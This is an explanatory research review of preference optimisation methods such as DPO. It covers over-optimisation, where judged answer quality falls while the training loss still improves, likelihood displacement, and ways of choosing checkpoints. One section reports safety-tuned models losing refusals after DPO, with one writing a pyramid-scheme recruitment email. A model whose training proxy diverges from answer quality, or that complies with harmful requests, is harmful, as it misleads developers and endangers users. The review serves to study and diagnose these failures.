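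*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends the opposite for training on solutions with long chains of reasoning. With the number of updates fixed, more epochs on a smaller dataset produced much better benchmark results than fewer epochs on a larger one. The two studies differ in both their tasks and their measures. On the customer tasks, fresh data gave a lower validation loss, but the researchers checked answer quality on only 50 examples per model. The reasoning study recommends deciding when to stop training by how many training tokens the model predicts correctly, which is a measure of memorisation, but it does not explain why memorisation helps.

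### Comparisons between runs and within a run

The favourable results mostly compare models trained for the same number of epochs, or models taken at their lowest loss. Such models are likely to be similarly overconfident, so differences in loss are more likely to reflect differences in what they have learned. When models are compared across epochs, their confidence also changes, and this can dominate the loss.

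How well loss predicts answer quality also depends on the type of answer. Good translations of a text share much of their wording, and the metrics measure closeness to one of them. The customer datasets used answers refined to meet a single set of criteria. On such tasks, loss has been a good guide across model sizes and, within one training recipe, across learning rates. The evidence that more data or a lower loss improves answers is much weaker for general advice or creative writing.

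Rafailov and colleagues' contrast between instruction tuning and direct alignment is only partly right. It has some support, because loss can help choose a learning rate for supervised fine-tuning when the model and dataset are fixed. But the best-known instruction-tuning experiments had already shown that loss was a poor guide to when to stop training. Whether scores after fine-tuning predict the results of later reinforcement learning is a separate question, because a model that assigns very high probability to its answers produces less varied responses for reinforcement learning to use.

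## Experiments that compare preference loss with win rate

In preference optimisation, the loss and the win rate usually improve together early in training. Later the loss can keep falling while the model's answers get worse, and in some runs the checkpoint with the best answers does not have the lowest held-out loss. How much this matters depends on how far training lets the model move from its starting point.

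### The experiment with Reddit summaries

In their 2024 experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained openly published Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned each model on the summarisation data with cross-entropy loss. Then they trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, each labelled with which summary a human judged better. This preference training lasted one epoch, or about 720 updates of 128 pairs each.

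They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each model size and method, 63 combinations in all, and kept the learning rate fixed. For each run, they evaluated the final model and four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints on 256 held-out posts. The model summarised each post, and GPT-4 Turbo chose between that summary and the one in the dataset. They randomised the order of the two summaries because model judges tend to favour one position. They also measured the loss, preference accuracy and KL distance on 256 held-out prompts.

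### Win rate against KL distance

Across runs with different $\beta$, the team found that the win rate first rose with KL distance and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. Many runs with a small $\beta$, which constrains the model only loosely, reached their best win rate a quarter of the way through the epoch, after about 23,000 pairs. Their win rate then declined while the KL distance kept growing. The decline therefore began before the model had seen any pair twice during preference training.

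Over-optimisation was worst in small models. At the same $\beta$, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did and over-optimised almost immediately. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO kept models closer to the reference, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Over-optimisation also occurred with DPO and SLiC in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

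To describe the rise and fall, they borrowed a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to reinforcement learning with a reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),\qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants to fit, and the win rate replaces the reward $R$. The formula gives zero at a distance of zero, but the starting model already wins some comparisons, so the formula is best read as the gain in win rate over the starting model. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a/b$ is 2, for example, the gain peaks at $d = 2.7$, a KL distance of 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at $d = 7.4$, a KL distance of about 55 nats.

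This formula had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in the KL distance. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so most of the improvement came from taking the square root of the KL distance, not from the logarithm. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a peak but weak evidence for this formula. The two curves differ mainly far beyond the peak: under the quadratic in $d$, the whole gain is lost at 4 times the KL distance of the peak, and under the logarithmic formula at 7.4 times.

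The formula also can't replace judged samples, because a developer must judge answers from several checkpoints to estimate $a$ and $b$. The results for different model sizes suggest that these constants would have to be estimated again for each size.

### Could the design have hidden a correlation?

Rafailov and colleagues plotted the loss and the preference accuracy of their checkpoints against win rate. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and the weak one for IPO came from differences in model size. One reason for caution is that the checkpoints came from runs with different $\beta$, and the same change in a model produces a different loss at each $\beta$. An invented example shows how this could hide a real relationship:

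| Run | Checkpoint | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.05$ | Early | 0.60 | 50% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | Late | 0.44 | 60% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | Early | 0.47 | 42% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | Late | 0.31 | 48% |

In both runs, the later checkpoint has a lower loss and a higher win rate, but across all four checkpoints the correlation between loss and win rate is almost zero. The run with the larger $\beta$ has lower losses because it needs only a tenth of the change in log-probability to reach a given margin. It also has lower win rates because the model has hardly changed.

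Pooling could therefore explain why the loss did not correlate with win rate. It is a poorer explanation for preference accuracy, because $\beta$ does not rescale accuracy and accuracy showed no relation to win rate within any model size.

A correlation coefficient can also miss a relationship that rises and then falls. If accuracy rises steadily from 60 to 68 per cent over five checkpoints while the win rate is 50, 55, 60, 55 and then 50 per cent, the correlation is zero, even though accuracy determines the win rate exactly. But a developer who knew only the accuracy would not know which checkpoint had the highest win rate.

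Measurement error weakens any correlation further. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent and an accuracy near 60 per cent each have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the checkpoints' true win rates had a standard deviation of 6 points and their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.5. This much noise could hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

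Many of the loosely constrained runs had reached their best win rate by about the first checkpoint, so the checkpoints were too widely spaced for the plots to show much of the period when the model was still improving.

### An explanation based on unseen tokens

Rafailov and colleagues suggest why a model could fit the preferences well and still write badly. Besides the proof that many models share one loss, they use an interpretation of DPO in which the model's score for each token includes an estimate of how well the answer can continue. That estimate depends on every possible next token, including tokens that never follow in the training data. If $v_j$ is the estimated value of continuing with token $j$, the combined value is

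$$V = \beta\log\sum_j \pi_{\text{ref}}(j)\,e^{v_j/\beta}.$$

For a large $\beta$ this is close to the average of the $v_j$, and for a small $\beta$ it is close to the maximum, so one overestimated token can dominate. If the reference model chooses a token 2 per cent of the time, and that token's value is wrongly estimated at 1 when every token's true value is 0, the error in $V$ is 0.03 with $\beta = 1$ but 0.61 with $\beta = 0.1$. This fits the finding that loosely constrained runs over-optimise soonest, but it is an interpretation, since DPO never computes $V$ during training and the experiment did not measure such errors in the Pythia models.

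### Reliance on answer length

Length is a simple feature that a model can learn from preference data, because raters often prefer longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues had each trained model summarise held-out posts, and measured how much of the variation in $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ summary length explained. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and more when the KL budget was small. They propose that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, relies more on simple features.

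Part of this pattern may arise because the quantity they measured is a sum over tokens, and the terms are positive on average for a model's own samples. Longer summaries would therefore tend to have larger sums even if training had taught the model nothing about length.

Length alone is unlikely to explain the over-optimisation. In a separate test, the team retrained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty. Its length-corrected win rates were higher, but it still over-optimised, perhaps more strongly than before.

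### Separating the judge from the raters

People chose the preferred summaries in the training data, but GPT-4 judged the trained models. If GPT-4 uses different criteria, a model could become better at predicting the human choices while its win rate fell. This would produce a weak correlation between preference loss and win rate even if training worked perfectly.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ruled out that explanation in a simulation. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model and treated its preferences as ground truth. They used this "golden" model to relabel all the pairs in four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They also used it to evaluate the trained models' answers, so the labels and the evaluations came from the same source.

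The language models had 770 million parameters and were trained with the IPO loss, either offline or online. In offline training, the model learned from the fixed set of relabelled pairs. In online training, it generated new pairs of answers throughout, and a smaller preference model, also trained on the relabelled pairs, chose the better answer in each. Both methods therefore got all their information about the golden model's preferences from the same data.

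The offline models ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online models stayed slightly below 50 per cent. Yet the online models generally had higher win rates at the same KL distance, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets.

Accuracy also had little correlation with win rate across checkpoints from the same offline run. Settings were fixed within each run, so pooling different $\beta$ values can't explain this. The simulation is therefore the strongest support for the result of Rafailov and colleagues, although its models were small and it measured accuracy on the training pairs rather than on held-out ones.

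Tang and colleagues attribute the online models' low accuracy to training data that keeps changing. As soon as a model learns to rank one batch of its own answers, it starts writing different ones. It never has to become good at ranking any fixed set of pairs, but it keeps becoming more likely to write better answers.

### Early agreement and later divergence

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) followed the start of training more closely than the Reddit experiment, which had few early checkpoints. They used a slightly different measure called ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Preference accuracy compares how much the two probabilities have changed since training began.

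The difference matters because DPO starts from the reference model's rankings, many of which are wrong. Let $k$ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one under the trained model. Let $c$ be the reverse difference under the reference model, so that $c$ is positive when the reference model favours the rejected answer. The DPO margin is then

$$m = \beta\,(k + c).$$

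The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if $k$ is at least zero, which means the margin is at least $\beta c$ and the loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the ranking is right. With $c = -10$, the ranking is right from the start and stays right unless the loss rises above 1.31. A gap of 10 is not extreme for long answers, since it is 0.05 per token over 200 tokens.

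Chen and colleagues used DPO to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's conversation data. At the point of lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider margins on pairs it already ranked correctly. Published models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning also ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly on most common preference datasets.

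They then compared ranking accuracy with win rate over one epoch of DPO, using 500 answers per evaluation and GPT-4 as judge. At first the two rose together. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still declining at that point, so a developer who stopped training at its minimum would have trained for too long.

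A second experiment varied the reference model's influence by multiplying $c$ in the formula above by a factor between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate were more strongly correlated when the factor was large. The team suspects that increasing the margins too much damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

This partly reconciles the results. A better fit to the preferences is a reasonable sign of better answers when the model is close to the reference model, but it can accompany worse answers when the model is far from it. A plot that includes both regions may therefore show no correlation. The early agreement probably extends to preference accuracy, since both measures rise as margins widen, but this is not certain because they count different pairs as correct. The win rates also came from prompts in the training set.

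### Replications with newer models

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models for several epochs on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from various language models. Their base models included Llama 3.1 8B and two 7B Mistral models. Under DPO, the win rate against the initial model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably.

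In these runs, checkpoints with higher evaluation loss had better win rates, so choosing the one with the lowest loss meant choosing a worse model. In the instruction-tuning experiments behind InstructGPT and LIMA, the lowest cross-entropy loss also failed to identify the best checkpoint. Instruction tuning and preference optimisation therefore differ little in how useful loss is for deciding when to stop training.

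He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, used Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Anthropic's conversation data and GPT-5.2 as judge. As the KL distance from the reference model grew, DPO's preference accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, while its win rate peaked and then fell. Memorisation of the training pairs can't explain this divergence, because the model hadn't seen the held-out pairs. It had learned something general about which existing answers people prefer, even though the answers it wrote itself got worse.

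They also measured how well the implicit reward ranks answers the model has just written. After a fifth of an epoch, it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 60.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs. By the end of the epoch, agreement had fallen to 54.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that the split arises because the held-out pairs still contain the kind of answers the model was trained to rank, while the model's own answers become less and less like them.

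Accuracy and win rate also diverged as the team added more data. Preference accuracy stopped improving at about half of the dataset, but win rates continued to rise.

In a well-tuned run, the win rate can fall very little after its peak. In a comparison of training costs, the same team's DPO run peaked at a win rate of 84.7 per cent against the model before preference training and ended at 84.4. However, finding good settings required a search over six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, and such a search needs a measure other than the loss to identify the best settings.

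The two comparisons of offline and online training gave different results. He and colleagues found higher win rates at small KL distances with DPO than with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and a separate reward model. DPO's final win rate was higher on Anthropic's data (84.3 against 81.6 per cent), but GRPO's was higher after training on UltraFeedback (74.2 against 69.1 per cent). In the simulation by Tang and colleagues, online training was generally ahead. The labels there came from a neural network of the same type as the reward model, which may have made them easier for it to learn than human judgements.

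The GRPO run did have one advantage for monitoring, because its reward score and win rate rose together over the whole range the team evaluated. The reward model scored answers the language model was generating at that point in training, whereas DPO loss and preference accuracy are always calculated on a fixed set of answers from other sources.

None of these experiments shows what happens in the largest models. Over-optimisation became weaker between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters in the Reddit experiment, and Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger models. The replications with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters show that the problem is not limited to Pythia, but these models are still small by commercial standards.

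### Choosing a checkpoint without the loss

The most direct substitute is to save several checkpoints, have each one answer the same prompts and let a judge compare the answers. The win rate can be monitored this way during training, although Barla and colleagues say this is impossible, but it requires many comparisons. If two models have win rates near 50 per cent that differ by 3 points, detecting the difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level takes about 2,100 independent prompts per model. With the 256 prompts of the Reddit experiment, two equally good models would appear to differ by 5 points or more about a quarter of the time. The judge's biases, including any preference for long answers, also affect which model is chosen.

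A developer can also set a KL budget, which is a maximum distance from the reference model, and stop training or raise $\beta$ when the model reaches it. This takes less work than judging answers, because estimating the distance requires samples from the model but no judge. Tang and colleagues used one answer to each of 256 prompts. The limit is hard to choose because the best distance depends on the model and the method. In one comparison by He and colleagues, DPO had a win rate of 84.9 per cent at a KL distance of 17, while their own method reached 87.8 per cent at a distance of 47. The developer therefore needs to calibrate the budget with judged samples before using it to guide similar runs.

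Another candidate is the sign of the preferred answer's implicit reward, which is positive if training has made that answer more likely. Jiaqiang Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, tested 16 DPO configurations on a model with 9 billion parameters that handles simulated customer-service requests. The paper gives details of three:

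| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Steps | Reward of preferred answer | Margin | Preference accuracy | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score |
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.000008 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks |

Preference accuracy hardly differed between the three runs, and the run whose model lost earlier skills had the widest margin. Only the sign of the preferred answer's reward distinguished the good run from the failed ones. The evidence is weak because there were only 161 preference pairs, the pairs came from the same tasks as the evaluation, and the failed runs also trained for longer.

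The rule does not hold generally. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, preferred answers became less likely even while win rates improved. A strongly negative reward may be a useful warning in a particular setup, but a slightly negative one is not a reason to discard a checkpoint.

### Changing the training instead

Some researchers try to prevent the divergence, so that the choice of checkpoint matters less, for example by training on fresh answers from the current model. To test why this helped in their simulation, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. The results were hardly better than with the original dataset, except on general chat. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The benefit seems to depend on each pair resembling what the model is writing at that point in training.

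Better answers in the dataset did not solve the problem either. A new model trained offline on pairs generated by the strong final model of an online run improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs that resembled the starting model's answers worked better. Larger language models did not close the gap between offline and online training.

Ultra-DPO keeps the DPO loss on human preferences and adds a term in which the model writes new answers and scores them with its own implicit reward. With a weight of 0.03 on the added term, the win rate on Anthropic's data rose from 84.3 to 87.8 per cent. At a weight of 0.05 it reached 86.9 per cent and then collapsed to 54.9, and at 0.10 it ended at 2.2 per cent. The implicit reward ranks the model's own answers only slightly better than chance, so relying on it too much is dangerous, and developers would still need judged samples to notice a collapse.

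Barla and colleagues propose a pessimistic ensemble, PEPO. They divide the preference data into two or more parts and train a separate model on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. Because the team used LoRA, the models share most of their weights and the ensemble needs little extra memory. To score an answer, PEPO takes the lowest probability any member assigns it, after a correction for each prompt, and then rescales the results to sum to one.

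Ignoring the correction, suppose one member gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4, 0.02 and 0.58. The minima are 0.4, 0.02 and 0.2, which become 0.65, 0.03 and 0.32 after rescaling. The second answer nearly disappears because only one member supports it. An answer that one model overrates by accident is unlikely to keep a high probability unless the others make the same mistake.

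The program can sample answers without computing the minimum for every possible answer, which would be infeasible. One member proposes an answer, and the program accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum for that answer divided by the proposer's own probability. In the example, the program accepts 62 per cent of proposals. Rejected proposals waste time, so the team used a faster token-by-token approximation in its large experiments.

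With enough ensemble members, the win rate rose and then stayed level instead of falling. Three were enough for the Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member had less training data. At its best epoch for each model, PEPO won 76.1 per cent of comparisons with the initial Llama model and 87.2 per cent with the initial Mistral model. The better of two rival methods designed to limit over-optimisation reached 70.7 and 82.8 per cent.

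PEPO's mathematical guarantee covers only an idealised case with a finite list of prompts and answers. Generating text is also slower than with DPO. PEPO produces a rule for combining several models rather than a single set of weights, so developers can't use the result as the starting point for further training.

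## Measurements of answer probabilities during preference optimisation

As the DPO loss falls, both answers in a training pair often become less likely, the rejected one faster than the preferred one. The lost probability moves to answers that no rater compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers during training. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example opposite in meaning.

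### Why the preferred answer can become less likely

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Each gradient is the direction in which a change to the parameters raises that log-probability fastest. A small step of gradient descent on the DPO loss for one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, and the log-probabilities change by

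$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) = c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w^\top g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l) = c\,\big(g_w^\top g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $c$ is the learning rate times $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The first change minus the second is $c\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin widens. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever $g_w^\top g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$.

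Suppose the rejected answer uses a certain phrase twice and the preferred answer uses it once. In a toy model with one parameter for the phrase and one for the rest of the rejected answer, the gradients might be $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$. The step then lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by $c$ and the rejected answer's by $3c$, because it pushes against the phrase twice and in favour of it only once. An opening that both answers share word for word does not have this effect, because it adds the same amount to both gradients and cancels out of the step.

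Answers with no words in common can also have similar gradients. At each position, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the model scores a token by multiplying its vector with the hidden state. When training favours one token over another, it moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

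For example, let the vectors be (1, 0) for "No", (1.2, 0.5) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". "Never" is the stronger negative, so the direction from "Never" to "No", which is (−0.2, −0.5), points slightly towards "Yes". Moving the hidden state by that amount lowers the score of "No" by 0.2 and that of "Never" by 0.49, and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state is frozen, training on one pair of single-token answers never makes the preferred token less likely, so any such drop comes from changes to the hidden state.

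For longer answers, they derive a similarity score from the same analysis. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states over all positions in the preferred and rejected answers. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w^\top H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. To test this, the team ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by their score, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group with DPO. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with low scores. Two simpler measures of similarity, the edit distance between the answers and the product of their last hidden states, did not predict the falls.

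The CHES score partly reflects length, because almost all products of hidden states are positive and a longer rejected answer contributes more of them. In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was often longer. The difference in length would have been a useful third measure to compare.

Other pairs in the dataset can also change an answer's probability. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a whole dataset instead of a single pair, many of the preferred answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between answers. Their theorem for a single step leaves out the products between different answers' gradients, so it can't predict these decreases.

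### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe the same pattern with three terms: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected answers, degradation into merely suppressing them, and dispersion of probability to unseen answers. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and find

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial \pi_l}{\partial L/\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}.$$

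If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.002, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability, $\pi_l$. As $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the gradient with respect to it grows without limit and the gradient for the preferred answer vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops promoting preferred answers, whose probabilities then fall along with those of the rejected answers because the two share many tokens and patterns.

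This argument's claim about exploding gradients is weaker than it looks. Training adjusts parameters, not probabilities, and the natural unit for a language model's output is the log-probability. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are equal in size and opposite in sign, $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the preferred answer and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the rejected one. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar scale.

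This also weakens the paper's explanation of why reinforcement learning with a reward model did better. PPO beat DPO on six of seven measures in a test on Chinese poems and slogans, and the team attributes this to the balanced gradients of reward-model training. But DPO's gradients are just as balanced when expressed in log-probabilities. The explanation based on shared tokens and patterns doesn't depend on the exploding gradients, and it agrees with the analysis by Razin and colleagues.

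The team also trained a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers, of which 4 were preferred for some prompt, 4 were always rejected and 2 never appeared in the data. The preferred answers first became more likely, but over hundreds of passes through the data their probability fell and that of the unseen answers rose. Real DPO runs usually make about one pass, and the team says the toy model amplifies the effect.

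### Experiments with a single preference pair

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with short answers and a small dataset. They gave models a statement, asked whether it was something the model would say, and trained for a one-word answer. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of answer words.

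Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. After five steps, the probability of the opposite answer, "Yes", had risen by 0.40. But by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, and at step 100 it was split between "no" and "No", both with a leading space.

The size of the drop in a preferred answer's probability did not indicate which words gained probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to other spellings of "Yes". When a Gemma-2B base model was trained to prefer "No" without the supervised stage, the probability of "No" fell by only 0.10, but "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

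In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar test with short sequences. Their toy model chooses one of three actions, $a_0$, $a_1$ or $a_2$, three times in a row, so it can produce 27 sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network on three demonstrations. Then they trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single judgement that $(a_1, a_1, a_0)$ is better than $(a_0, a_0, a_0)$. They tried $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

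With all three losses, a large share of the probability ended up on a few sequences outside the preference data, and the preferred sequence could lose most of its probability. The pattern was similar for every $\beta$. Results varied considerably between repeated runs, and in some DPO runs the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. This variation fits the proof that many different models minimise the loss. The choice of sequences may have contributed, because the rejected sequence is a single action, which is also the last action of the preferred sequence.

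In such small experiments, researchers can calculate the probability of every possible answer, which they can't do for a real language model. In the tree, however, only the one judgement makes any sequence better or worse than another. The experiment therefore shows that probability moves away from the compared answers, but not that the results are worse.

### Loss of refusals in safety-tuned models

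Safety training offers a clearer test, because a judge can easily sort answers to a dangerous request into refusals and compliance. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A refusal counted as better than compliance, and a reward model ranked the answers when both refused or both complied.

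After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. It dropped by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Before training, Llama refused twice when asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email afterwards. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, since the team trained the models only to refuse.

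In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the pair showed only which refusal the reward model scored higher. Compliance then has the same role as the gibberish in the earlier three-answer example, because the pair never ranks it below another answer. The reward model's scoring did not cause the result, as breaking ties at random gave similar results.

The team chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, ten times the rate in the Reddit experiment. A lower rate might have lost fewer refusals. Training was also short, with about 370 preference pairs and a dozen updates. The experiment shows that behaviour can shift in the opposite direction to the one intended while the DPO loss falls, but not how often this happens with ordinary settings and more varied data. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, and infer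 that displacement may often be harmless in that setting.

### Falling probabilities and better answers

Some fall in the preferred answers' probability is to be expected even when training goes well. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before they start DPO. If that works perfectly, the preferred answers are in effect samples from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average change in their log-probability is then

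$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big].$$

Any change to the model therefore lowers the average. Suppose the reference model gives concise and rambling answers equally often, and training raises the share of concise answers to 90 per cent. The average log-probability of the reference model's answers changes by $0.5\ln 1.8 + 0.5\ln 0.2$, or −0.51, although users would probably prefer the new model.

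In the Reddit experiment, the win rate first rose and then fell as the preferred summaries became less likely. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that under the standard procedure, the preferred answers must become somewhat less likely for the model to improve. This holds only when the reference model closely matches the preferred answers. Otherwise, training can make those answers more likely and still improve the model.

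Yan and colleagues tested four sources of preference pairs on mathematics problems. The preferred solutions came either from Baichuan2-33B, the model in training, or from the dataset's own solutions. The rejected ones came from Baichuan2-33B or from a weaker Qwen model. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' solutions, and before DPO, 44.5 per cent of them received full marks:

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Change in log-probability per token, preferred | Change in log-probability per token, rejected | Full marks after DPO |
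|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Own | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Own | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

The preferred answers became less likely only in the run that produced the best model. A smaller, 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same pairs showed the same pattern, with a larger fall of 0.05 per token. Preferred and rejected answers therefore do not always both become less likely, contrary to the common description, and here the fall in the preferred answers' probability was not a sign of failure.

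Yan and colleagues attribute the best run's success to the slow decline in the probability of its rejected answers. This explanation fits the best run but not the ranking of the others. With the smaller model, the probability of rejected answers fell most when the preferred answers came from the dataset and the rejected ones from Baichuan2-33B, yet this run had the second-best score. The four sources also differ in the quality and style of their solutions, which could explain the scores even if displacement had no effect.

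Shi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a higher likelihood of preferred answers does not necessarily mean better performance.

The probability of one long answer is too small to matter directly. Before DPO, Baichuan2-33B assigned its own solutions an average log-probability of −0.36 per token. At that rate, a 300-token solution has a probability of about $10^{-47}$, and reducing it to zero would add almost nothing to the probability of other answers. A fall in an answer's probability matters only if a whole class of similar answers has become less likely, as happened with the refusals. Researchers must sample answers from the model to find out whether this has happened, and someone must judge the new answers to determine whether they are worse.

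### Remedies and their measured effects

One remedy is to add the cross-entropy loss on the preferred answer, with a weight $\gamma$, to the DPO loss. The added term pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up with constant strength, while DPO's push, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, weakens as the margin $m$ widens. In the example with the repeated phrase, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of zero, any $\gamma$ above 0.05 makes the preferred answer more likely.

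DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a push only when needed. It replaces the margin with

$$m - \beta\lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right).$$

The penalty is zero as long as the preferred answer is at least as likely as under the reference model. In the earlier case, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is 0.31, but the DPO-Positive loss with $\lambda = 3$ is 0.97, which is higher than at the start of training. The method thus removes the reward for lowering the probabilities of both answers together, but it does not control which unseen answers become more or less likely.

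A third approach leaves the loss alone and removes pairs whose answers are too similar. Razin and colleagues compared filtering with the plain cross-entropy term, though not with DPO-Positive, in their refusal experiment. The filter kept the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, corrected for length:

| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred answers, Gemma | Change in log-probability of preferred answers, Llama | Effect on refusals |
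|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with cross-entropy term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger increase than with the cross-entropy term |

With filtering, the preferred answers still became much less likely, but the models refused more often. For Gemma, the fall was three-quarters as large as in the run where the model had lost so many refusals. Probability evidently moved to different responses in the two runs, and the preferred answers' log-probability alone could not have shown which result was good.

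The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers, which had higher scores than mixed pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer. Keeping only the mixed pairs might therefore work as well when labels are available. DPO on mixed pairs written by various other models and labelled by people also avoided the drop. One drawback of filtering is that only about 18 pairs remained. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when the team kept more.

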